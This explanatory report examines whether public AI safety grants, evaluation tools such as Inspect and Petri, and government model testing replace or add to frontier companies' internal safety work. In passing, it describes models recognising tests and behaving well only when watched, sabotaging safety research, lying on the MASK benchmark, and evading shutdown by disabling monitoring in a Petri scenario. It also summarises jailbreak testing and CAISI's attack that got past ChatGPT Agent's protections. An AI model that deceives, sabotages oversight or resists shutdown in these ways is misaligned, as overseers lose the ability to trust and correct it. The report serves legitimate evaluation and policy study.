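OpenAI says its money doesn't influence how UK AISI selects projects and only increases the number of approved projects that can go ahead. At the average grant size, the money would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects, so OpenAI is unlikely to have picked projects to save its own staff work. But the companies have some connection with the programme's direction. UK AISI says that expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus". One of the seven, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Both are also academics with relevant expertise, and there is no sign that either steered grants towards a company's interests.

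The grant isn't good evidence of crowding in either. OpenAI gave the money to outsiders, so the grant doesn't show whether its own team grew. OpenAI might also have given the money to another alignment charity if the Alignment Project hadn't existed. Better evidence would be a record of how many people at OpenAI worked on theory before and after 2025, or an example of a funded result that its staff developed further.

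### The researchers who left

In 2026, several people behind the Alignment Project left UK AISI to start a nonprofit called Resolution, which launched as Sequent. They included UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of the alignment team went with him. They joined forces with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how models develop during training.

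Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to be confident that the system will behave well in situations nobody can test. Its founders plan to pursue many theoretical and experimental ideas at once and to automate much of the work with AI. They considered joining a company, which would have given them easier access to frontier models, but decided against it because they want to be free to speak out loudly if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard. They also believe that safety research at companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental, and that a team inside a company would be drawn into its urgent work even if the company had promised otherwise.

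The founders had an interest in saying this because they were raising money and hiring. The publication counts give their claim some support, but less than they seem to, because outside researchers concentrate on much the same topics as companies and a single topic can include several quite different approaches. OpenAI partly agrees with the founders, since it asks outsiders for work that is "uncorrelated" with its own.

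Correlation matters because similar methods tend to fail together. Suppose all the companies' methods work only if one assumption is true, and it has a 60% chance of being true. Another team using the same assumption adds very little. An independent approach with only a 10% chance of success raises the chance that something works from 60% to 64%. The case for public funding of unusual research depends more on this independence than on the quality of any one project. This reasoning also implies that most of the projects will fail, so a government that judged its grants by how many projects companies adopted would probably stop too early.

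The founders don't say outright why they left government, but they may have wanted a bigger budget than UK AISI could offer. They say a large new organisation is needed, and they wanted $100–150 million to begin with and at least ten times as much later, mostly for automated research. UK AISI's planned budget for all its work was about $80 million a year. Their wish to speak freely about obstacles is a reason not to join a company, but it doesn't explain leaving UK AISI, which was already outside the companies. UK AISI also had priority access to leading models, which Resolution may have to negotiate for.

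Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally do, but it doesn't offer shares as frontier companies do. By comparison, the Alignment Project planned to take three to four months just to choose its first projects, and it announced them nearly seven months after it opened.

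UK AISI lost much of the group that had designed and supervised its main programme of basic research. The government dropped its plan for a second round in the same year. The two may be connected, though UK AISI hasn't linked them. The existing grants continue, and in August UK AISI was still offering grant-holders help from its alignment team. It also has people who test models for misaligned behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models would sabotage safety research, and none of these researchers is among Resolution's named founders. UK AISI probably lost the most expertise in theory and in judging other people's theory, a skill that a grant programme needs.

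The loss to the field is smaller, because Resolution plans to publish most of its work and one of its researchers co-authored the midtraining study. But the episode changes the case for public grants. When the Alignment Project opened with £15 million, Transformer compared it with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. A year later Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave one organisation more than four times the whole £27 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments for AI safety, security and building up the field at $351 million in 2025 and forecasts more than $1 billion in 2026.

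If a philanthropy will pay for a project, a public grant for the same project may replace private money without affecting any company. Money also seems to be less scarce than people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution, which doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, admits that its hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. If so, public money would add most by increasing the number of researchers, either through training or by bringing people in from other fields, as the Alignment Project did with economists and physicists. This fits the evidence from other industries, where more people with relevant PhDs led companies to do more research of their own.

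It is uncertain whether companies will use any of the theory. Resolution says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build frontier-scale models. This claim is partly an argument for Resolution's own larger organisation, but it also means that the benefits of this research to companies are still mostly hypothetical.

### Two other public programmes

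The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started earlier. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (February 2023) invited proposals for foundational research on AI systems whose safety could be established with high confidence. NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round, which went to 11 projects according to the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The average was about $1 million per project, roughly two-thirds more than in the British programme.

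Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the $20 million in the forum announcement *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, which also mentions a year of negotiation. The private money may have helped persuade NSF to spend public money on a subject that few people in government were discussing at the time. NSF's last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and it has since archived the call.

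Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) provides better evidence of how public and company research relate, because it changed its plans in response to what companies were doing. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally had three parts: building mathematical tools for describing a system and proving that it is safe, developing AI able to use those tools, and trying them out in settings such as power grids. ARIA (2025) planned to spend £18 million of the budget on a single team for the second part, with applications due by 1 October 2025.

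ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of these abilities "to come online soon by default", which made a special team to develop them seem much less valuable. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, which they then did. His successor as programme director, Nora Ammann, confirms in her updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the money went to the mathematical tools instead.

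ARIA acted on the argument that public money should not fund work companies would do anyway. Its programmes are supposed to produce things that are unlikely to happen without it, and it decided that this one no longer met that standard. It moved nearly a third of the budget from machine learning, where companies spend the most, to mathematics, where they spend much less. This matches OpenAI's division of labour, and it is stronger evidence than OpenAI's announcement because ARIA gave up a plan it had already advertised.

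ARIA was reacting to more capable models, though, not to better safety research at companies. It expected companies, for reasons unrelated to safety, to produce an ability that its safety programme needed. The decision rested on a forecast, so no one can yet say whether ARIA was right.

Company progress also changed the last part of the programme, making the public research less useful without replacing it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a restricted channel with mathematical guarantees, instead of as a general chatbot. It concluded that companies were moving too fast for this, and that dangerous AI might become openly available anyway. Ammann adds that an international agreement to release powerful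 AI only through such channels had become less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA will publish its tools for anyone to use. Dalrymple expects frontier companies to want them for training models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. Companies could then train models to be better at writing software with a proof that it is correct. The public funding would also make the companies' models more capable, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on how much of the software people ask the models to prove correct.

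## Public evaluation tools and benchmarks

If public research replaces company safety work anywhere, it is probably in model testing, because companies can install testing software in minutes but have to do a lot of work before they can use a theorem or a new training method. The main example is Inspect, a free, open-source framework that UK AISI released in May 2024 for running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

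### How Inspect works

A team that wants to put the same thousand questions to models from three companies needs code that sends each question in the format each company's service expects, retries when the connection fails, marks the answers and records the results. Very little of this code depends on what the questions are about, so a team that writes its own mostly repeats other teams' work.

Inspect provides this common part and divides an evaluation into components. The data set is a table of questions, each with a target answer. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and the scorer compares that answer with the target. A log records the whole exchange so researchers can check it later.

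*Inspect*, UK AISI's online guide to its software, uses the Sally-Anne test as its worked example. The test shows whether a person understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model must predict where Hannah will look for it. The target answer is "pantry". The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and revise its answer. Since the answer may be a whole paragraph, the scorer uses a model to judge whether it amounts to "pantry". Researchers can repeat the test on another company's model by changing one setting.

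This test doesn't need a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, because the model only writes text. In a hacking test, the model also runs programs, which might damage the researcher's computer or reach the internet. Inspect can confine these programs using several standard systems, including Docker and Kubernetes, according to *Inspect*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

The worked example also shows that researchers using Inspect must check what their questions measure. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so she has no false belief about where it is. The guide's other sample question, about where some boots were at the beginning of a story, tests memory. Both questions may be useful as controls, but a model could answer them perfectly without understanding false beliefs, and Inspect would score the answers the same way. Researchers must also choose the solver, since dropping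 the self-criticism step could change the score without any change in the model.

### Apollo Research's switch

The clearest case of Inspect replacing other work is at Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Over about a year, its staff had built their own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples with it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo announced that, after a three-month trial, it would retire this framework and build all new evaluations in Inspect.

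Apollo's staff were sceptical of Inspect at first. Their own framework did exactly what they needed, and they could add features whenever they wanted. With Inspect, they would depend on maintainers who had other users to serve. They also disagreed with some of its design. For example, it was less strict than their own code about checking data types, which helps catch programming mistakes early. Moving their existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

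One reason for Apollo to switch was that it expected Inspect to provide features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's internal workings. Switching would also make it easier to share tests, because Apollo had found it painful to rewrite evaluations for partners who used other software. Another reason was the quality of UK AISI's support. Its developers often answered complex questions within hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

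Apollo still had to write its evaluations, move the old ones to Inspect and run them at scale. It also planned to put some of its engineering work into improving the public tool, starting with type checking, which Apollo had found lacking.

Apollo is not an internal safety team, so its decision is only indirect evidence about companies like OpenAI. Testing models is Apollo's main job, and it expected to spend the time it saved on research. A frontier developer could instead move the engineers it freed up to a new product. Apollo also made its announcement before most of the benefits had arrived, and it did not say how much staff time it had saved.

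### Contributors and the Engineering Playbook

Other organisations also write code for Inspect. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, its creator, JJ Allaire, counted over 50 contributors in 2024, including frontier developers and other governments' institutes. He also introduced a companion collection of ready-made tests. Many organisations had previously coded the same benchmarks separately, he writes, which wasted effort and meant that few outsiders checked the code. Tests in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task had been especially slow to set up, and the collection lets researchers start one with a single command.

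By 2026 the collection had grown from dozens of tests to more than 200, and Inspect had over 240 contributors, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. That total includes people who corrected a single line as well as people who wrote major features. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has built its own cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to it.

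The Playbook, which UK AISI released in 2026, covers the rest of what an organisation needs to test frontier models. It has five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework itself.
- **Isolate** covers how to contain a test, with stronger barriers for more dangerous work.
- **Connect** manages and records the calls that researchers make to companies' models, and controls their cost.
- **Run** provides researchers with machines, data and computing power.
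- **Scale** is for running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

The Playbook is partly code and partly advice, so it is less of a finished tool than Inspect. UK AISI wrote it for anyone who builds testing capacity, from a single researcher to an organisation that wants "their own AISI". A frontier developer already has large computers and systems for running models on them, so the last two layers probably save it little work. The advice on isolation could be more useful to a company, since a developer that is good at training models can still be careless about containing them.

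### Which frontier developers use Inspect

The companies' own documents support only a few of the claims in the easily found lists of Inspect's users. The most explicit evidence is in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The card doesn't mention Inspect in connection with xAI's other tests, and xAI chose its own safeguards. Its later cards don't credit Inspect by name. By August 2026, xAI was running most of its security tests through its own coding agent, Grok Build. Inspect can run agents from other software, so it's unclear whether xAI has stopped using it.

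Anthropic built its tool Petri on Inspect. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the people and software in it while a second model, the one being tested, responds. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception and other bad behaviour. For example, a researcher might ask the auditor to test whether an AI medical assistant will switch off a monitoring system to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), building on Inspect let the tool work with most companies' models.

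Anthropic's staff still had a lot to do. The first auditors asked leading questions, gave up too soon or badgered the model they were testing until it misbehaved, so the staff rewrote their instructions many times. They also wrote 36 scales for the judge. Inspect's log viewer couldn't show a conversation from several points of view or compare its branches side by side, so they built another. Inspect saved the staff some routine engineering, and they worked on a harder problem. It looks more like a complement to the company's work than a substitute for it, though Anthropic had already been using automated auditors for months and might have released something similar without Inspect.

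UK AISI, a public institute, tried Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release and later used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that Allaire founded, because it wanted the tool to be independent so that others would trust the results. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a joint project with UK AISI's Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems.

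xAI also built an internal audit tool from the second version of Petri, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports. So a framework that the British state paid for helped Anthropic build a tool, which xAI then adapted to test a competing model. A simple division between public supply and company demand doesn't describe this well, because each organisation used what another had made and added to it.

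The public code of the other two leading companies reveals less. OpenAI's *Frontier Evals* contains two of the company's tests, each with its own setup instructions, and doesn't mention Inspect, though OpenAI may still use Inspect for other tests. UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* explains how to run an Inspect version of Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself. Outsiders can therefore use those tests, but this doesn't show what Google DeepMind's own staff use.

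Inspect has free alternatives. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, used the OpenCompass framework for most of its tests and Inspect for those in which models act as agents. Without Inspect, a company might have adopted other free software instead of writing its own. In that case, the public money spent on Inspect saved the company less than the full cost of a new framework.

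### What a benchmark score leaves to the company

A benchmark saves a company the work of thinking up tasks, which is separate from the work of running them. AgentHarm, built by researchers from UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan with academics, gives a model imitation tools and instructions to carry out malicious tasks, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. A company that uses it doesn't have to invent these tasks, write the imitation tools or decide what counts as completing each one.

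xAI has published AgentHarm results for several models. The table sets them beside its results on CyBench and on MASK, which measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. Neither CyBench nor MASK is a government benchmark. The Grok 4.1 figures are for the version that reasons before it answers.

| Model and date of card | AgentHarm: harmful requests answered | CyBench: puzzles solved | MASK: dishonest answers |
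|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 14% | 39% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 30% | 53% | 27% (modified test) |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.9% (new grading) |

The company has to decide what score is good enough. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and that the company would continue to explore further safeguards such as real-time monitoring. Five months later, Grok 4.20 scored twice as badly, and xAI, which had already released the model, used almost exactly the same words about it. The benchmark revealed the problem, but a benchmark result cannot by itself delay a release. The two results may not be strictly comparable, since xAI had found with Grok 4 that instructions at the start of a conversation could change the score considerably.

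xAI's use of CyBench shows how much a threshold can matter. In 2025 the company considered its safeguards against hacking sufficient because models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. In April 2026 it argued that Grok 4.20 didn't add much risk because its score didn't exceed that of the best existing models. If every company used the second rule, all their models could become much better hackers without any of them appearing to add to the risk. The higher score itself is weak evidence, since the rise from 43% to 53% is only about four puzzles out of 40.

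A company also has to find out what its model can do when someone really tries. Two teams running the same public benchmark may allow different numbers of steps and attempts. The technical report that used Inspect for its agent tests allowed at most 75 messages per test and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in five about 67% of the time. Either 20% or 67% could be the correct figure, depending on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

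Testers using a refusal benchmark such as AgentHarm similarly have to decide how hard to push the model. AgentHarm includes jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, but the scores in the table come from tests without them. The scores therefore don't measure how a model would respond to a criminal who might try a jailbreak after a refusal.

The company also has to fix failures, and the score is of limited help with this. xAI added a refusal policy to the instructions that Grok 4 reads before each conversation, and later trained Grok 4.20 to reason about the policy. Its separate audit found that when the opening instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 committed violations in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the model being better at following instructions, but didn't say whether this also explained the AgentHarm result.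 Staff had to run and interpret another test to get even this partial diagnosis, and they would still have to decide how to make the model follow legitimate instructions without following harmful ones.

### How a test becomes a target

A benchmark has to stay the same for its scores to be comparable, but this also lets a company improve its score without making its model much safer. For example, a model might carry out 14 of a benchmark's 100 malicious tasks. After the company trains it on examples that resemble those 14, it might refuse all 100 but still carry out 12 of 100 new tasks. This can happen without cheating, because finding and fixing failures is a normal use of a test.

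It can also happen by accident if the questions and answers end up in the text that developers collect from the web for training. Google DeepMind's tests for Inspect come with encrypted solutions for this reason. The password is in the public instructions, so the encryption stops automatic collection but not a person who wants to look. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives resistance to this kind of contamination as the reason for including one programming benchmark.

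Grading changes can also make benchmark results hard to compare, as happened with MASK. Grok's reported dishonesty rate fell from 27% in April 2026 to 1.9% in August, but in between xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counted as lying. The change is sensible, since obvious role-playing doesn't deceive anyone, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the new grading and how much from a more honest model. The August card allows one fair comparison, with Grok 4.5 under the same rules, and it shows the rate rising from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.9% for the August model.

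Companies also choose which scores to publish. The August card has no AgentHarm result, so it doesn't show whether the 30% got better or worse. It does include results from HackerBench, xAI's own test. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the test's harmful or borderline hacking requests, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22% and 36%. Grok may be better at this, but xAI wrote the test and may have used it to tune its safeguards, the conflict of interest that Delaney and colleagues worried about. Public benchmarks let outsiders test a model themselves. Anyone with access to Grok 4.6 can run the public part of AgentHarm on it, but only xAI can run HackerBench.

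The most difficult problem is that a model may recognise the test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can get an excellent score and still be dangerous. After the AI Security Institute made its tests of research sabotage more realistic, models could no longer reliably distinguish the test software from ordinary use. When researchers asked directly, however, the models could still tell from the tasks which ones were alignment tests. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI pointed out that the model could also have known without mentioning it.

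Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) responded with 70 new scenarios and other changes to make tests harder to recognise. The third version has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Test designers will probably have to keep making such changes as models improve, so a government can't pay for a safety benchmark once and expect it to remain useful. The government could keep some questions secret so they stay useful longer, but then companies couldn't use those questions to find faults themselves.

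### Three American tools

Three American programmes have also produced free tools for testing or studying AI. One is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in 2019. It funded defences against inputs altered to fool a model, such as a road sign with stickers that make a car's camera misread it. GARD produced a test platform called Armory and paid for further work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences that IBM had released for free in 2018. Because this funding extended a tool IBM had already built, it is hard to say that public money replaced the company's effort.

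NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, released its own test platform, Dioptra, in 2024. It measures how much attacks reduce a model's performance, and NIST intended it for buyers of AI systems as well as developers. Dioptra overlaps with Armory more than with Inspect.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF supported with $9 million in 2024, runs large open-weight models on public computers and lets researchers send in experiments that read or change a model's internal numbers. Most university groups couldn't afford to run models of that size themselves. Frontier developers can already do all this with their own models, so the Fabric can replace little of their work. Outside researchers could still use it to discover something the companies don't know.

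Use of these tools by frontier developers is much harder to document than use of Inspect. xAI credits Inspect in its Grok 4 card but mentions none of the three. One likely reason is that much of the work on GARD and Dioptra dealt with image recognition, while frontier developers mostly need to test language models and the agents they build from them. UK AISI needed Inspect for its own tests of language models, so Inspect's developers were likely to run into the same problems as the companies.

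### Engineering and judgement

Public tools have replaced some engineering, mainly the code that runs a test and tracks the results. Apollo is the only organisation that has described in detail what it gave up. xAI and Anthropic evidently found Inspect useful, but they haven't published what they would have used instead or whether fewer of their staff now work on testing. So their use of Inspect is not evidence of crowding out, even though a tool like Inspect is the closest real equivalent to the finished tool in the economic model.

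There is little sign that public tools have replaced company staff's judgement. xAI's staff decided how to run the benchmarks, what the results meant and whether to release the models. Anthropic's staff decided what Petri should look for and how to recognise it. None of these tools comes with a rule about when a model is safe, so a company that stopped thinking about a risk after a good score would be choosing to rely on that score.

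A shared tool may also be better than the internal one it replaces. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that its internal refusal test had for some time run only the English questions from a set covering six languages, so its earlier model cards had reported the wrong results. Someone is more likely to notice such a mistake in a shared tool, because more people check its code. But all the users of a shared tool can miss the same fault, and here they include UK AISI, which uses Inspect to test the same companies' models.

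## Government testing alongside company teams

When a company uses a public tool such as Inspect, its own staff still run every test. Government institutes also run their own tests on companies' models, which is closer to the safety team's job. If government scientists have already tried to make a model misbehave, a company might decide that its own staff don't need to try as hard.

### How a government test works

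A government institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it, so testing starts with an agreement. These agreements are voluntary in Britain and the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that NIST wouldn't release the agreements because of "commercial sensitivities", so outsiders can't check what the companies promised.

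In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its two older partnerships continue under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part, though Meta is not among the participants.

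Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary version might refuse to help with a cyberattack, which would hide how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. Testers therefore use the unguarded version to learn what the model can do, and the ordinary one to learn how well the safeguards work.

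Government testers can bring in experts from other parts of government and do some of the work in classified settings. Few company teams could do the same, since judging whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme may require secret information about such programmes.

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI: to help governments understand the risks of AI, and to help developers make their systems more secure. Work that informs governments replaces little of what company safety teams do, because that isn't their purpose. Helping developers find weaknesses overlaps much more with company work, because the companies' own red teams look for the same faults.

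Government testers give the developer the findings it needs to fix a fault, but they may not publish them. UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 and reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. By then its US counterpart, CAISI, had stopped publishing its assessments, so the developer's own account may now be the only public one of a CAISI test. In both countries, the developer decides whether to release the model.

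### American arrangements since June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence. It also gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

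Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

The Trump administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It hadn't published them by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

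In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of AI companies.

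A classified test is also a poor replacement for a company's own tests. Agencies will share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is over the threshold without learning which tasks led to that result. Its staff would still have to find out what the model can do and how to prevent misuse.

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

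| Arrangement | Who tests or checks | When | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's voluntary work | UK AISI | Before and after release | Developer and government; UK AISI publishes some |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with other agencies | Before and after release | Developer and government; CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, with other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government; developers "as appropriate" |
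| White House accord | Company team and outside auditor | During training and use | Board committee |

The accord makes CAISI's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in an Associated Press report what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in April. White House officials had worried about his links to Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

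Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more money. A company that cut its own testing because CAISI tests its models would be taking a considerable risk, because it is not yet clear how the arrangement will affect CAISI's work.

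### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Outside testers can find security flaws that a company's own team has missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access, which helped them understand how the system was built. They later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

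CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block the attack. After further analysis, they found a way past those protections. OpenAI's security work had made the attack harder but hadn't prevented it, and a less persistent tester might have reported that the system was safe.

The testers' skills probably mattered. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a group with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent can fail the way ordinary software does or because someone misleads the model inside it, and a specialist in only one field could miss an attack that involves both kinds of failure.

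CAISI can't change OpenAI's product, so OpenAI's staff had to fix the flaws, probably its security engineers more than its alignment researchers. CAISI's test therefore created work inside the company, though it may also have replaced some if OpenAI would otherwise have paid its own staff or a contractor to look for the same flaws.

CAISI found these flaws in the released system, using what it had learned earlier. A test that ended on release day might have missed them, so the timing is also relevant to the 30 days in the executive order.

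### Joint research and a chemistry benchmark

Institutes and companies also do research together, as UK AISI and Google DeepMind do under a research agreement. A developer can contribute its closed models and records of how it trained them, and UK AISI can contribute staff and computing power. Because the company's researchers do part of the work, joint research is harder to describe as a replacement for company work than testing is.

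In the United States, Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, developed a benchmark called DualChem under a 2025 research agreement with CAISI. Scale released it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that a person might ask for a good or a bad reason, including questions about how to make a substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

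Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. Typical models answered about 50% correctly, and the best about 67%. These scores don't measure danger directly, since a correct answer may be as useful to a chemist doing legitimate work as to someone planning a poisoning. More worryingly, models answered most questions even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

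A developer can't fix this by making its model refuse every question with a possible harmful use, because that would make the model useless to many chemists. Its staff have to decide which answers carry too much risk for their benefit and train the model to make the same distinction. They also have to write their own training examples, because Scale withholds DualChem's test questions so that models can't learn them. DualChem is too recent for anyone to tell whether it has led a company to change a model.

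### Whether government tests replace company tests

CAISI is too small to replace much of what a frontier developer does. By May 2026, 21 months after the first agreements, it had completed more than 40 model evaluations. At $10 million a year, it would have received about $17.5 million in that time, which is less than $440,000 per evaluation even if it spent everything on them. The true cost was higher, because other agencies lent their experts and the companies provided the models, but a company that runs tests throughout training will need many more than CAISI can afford.

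CAISI also covers fewer risks than company teams do. According to Tom's Hardware, it mainly assesses whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A company also has to worry about models that leak private data or give dangerous medical advice. A company that dropped all the tests CAISI repeats would still need staff for the rest.

The documents that companies publish with new models offer some direct evidence on whether government testing replaces their own. Anthropic and UK AISI both used Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, so the government's test accompanied the company's.

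xAI allows a comparison over time, because it signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026. Its April card for Grok 4.20 included results from the public benchmarks AgentHarm and CyBench, but its August card for Grok 4.6 included neither. This could look as if xAI had left such tests to the government. But the August card did report results from xAI's own HackerBench, so the company seems to have replaced public benchmarks with a private one.

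These comparisons can't rule out the possibility that government testing replaced some of the companies' own. A system card lists the tests a company chose to report, but it doesn't show which tests the company would have run if no government had been testing its models. A company could also keep the same list of tests and put less effort into each.

If a company puts slightly less effort into its own tests because a government is also testing, it needn't matter, but a large drop in effort can cancel the benefit of the government's test. Suppose the company's tests miss 20 of every 100 serious flaws and the government's miss 40. If the two miss flaws independently, only 8 in 100 escape both. If the company then reduces its effort until it misses 50 in 100, 20 escape both, which is no better than when the company tested alone. The benefit is also smaller if both teams use similar methods.

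### More work and more influence for internal teams

Government tests can instead give internal teams more to do. Staff have to prepare a version of the model without safeguards, keep it secure and explain to the testers how the system works. When the testers report a fault, staff have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, repair it and check that the repair hasn't caused another. A company with no safety team would struggle to do any of this well.

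Government testing can give a company's safety team more work without increasing its total safety effort. If the team doesn't grow, the time it spends on government reports comes out of its other projects, perhaps long-term research that no outsider is asking about. The institute would then be choosing part of the team's agenda. This could be an improvement if the institute knows more about the danger, as it may with biological weapons, but it could also lead the team to neglect problems governments haven't noticed.

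Outside tests might also help the safety team in arguments within the company. A researcher who wants to delay a release has to persuade colleagues who may be thinking about customers and competitors. Those colleagues would find it harder to dismiss the researcher as too cautious if a government institute had independently found the same problem. The White House accord could help, because reports from the internal team and the outside auditor both go to a committee of the board.

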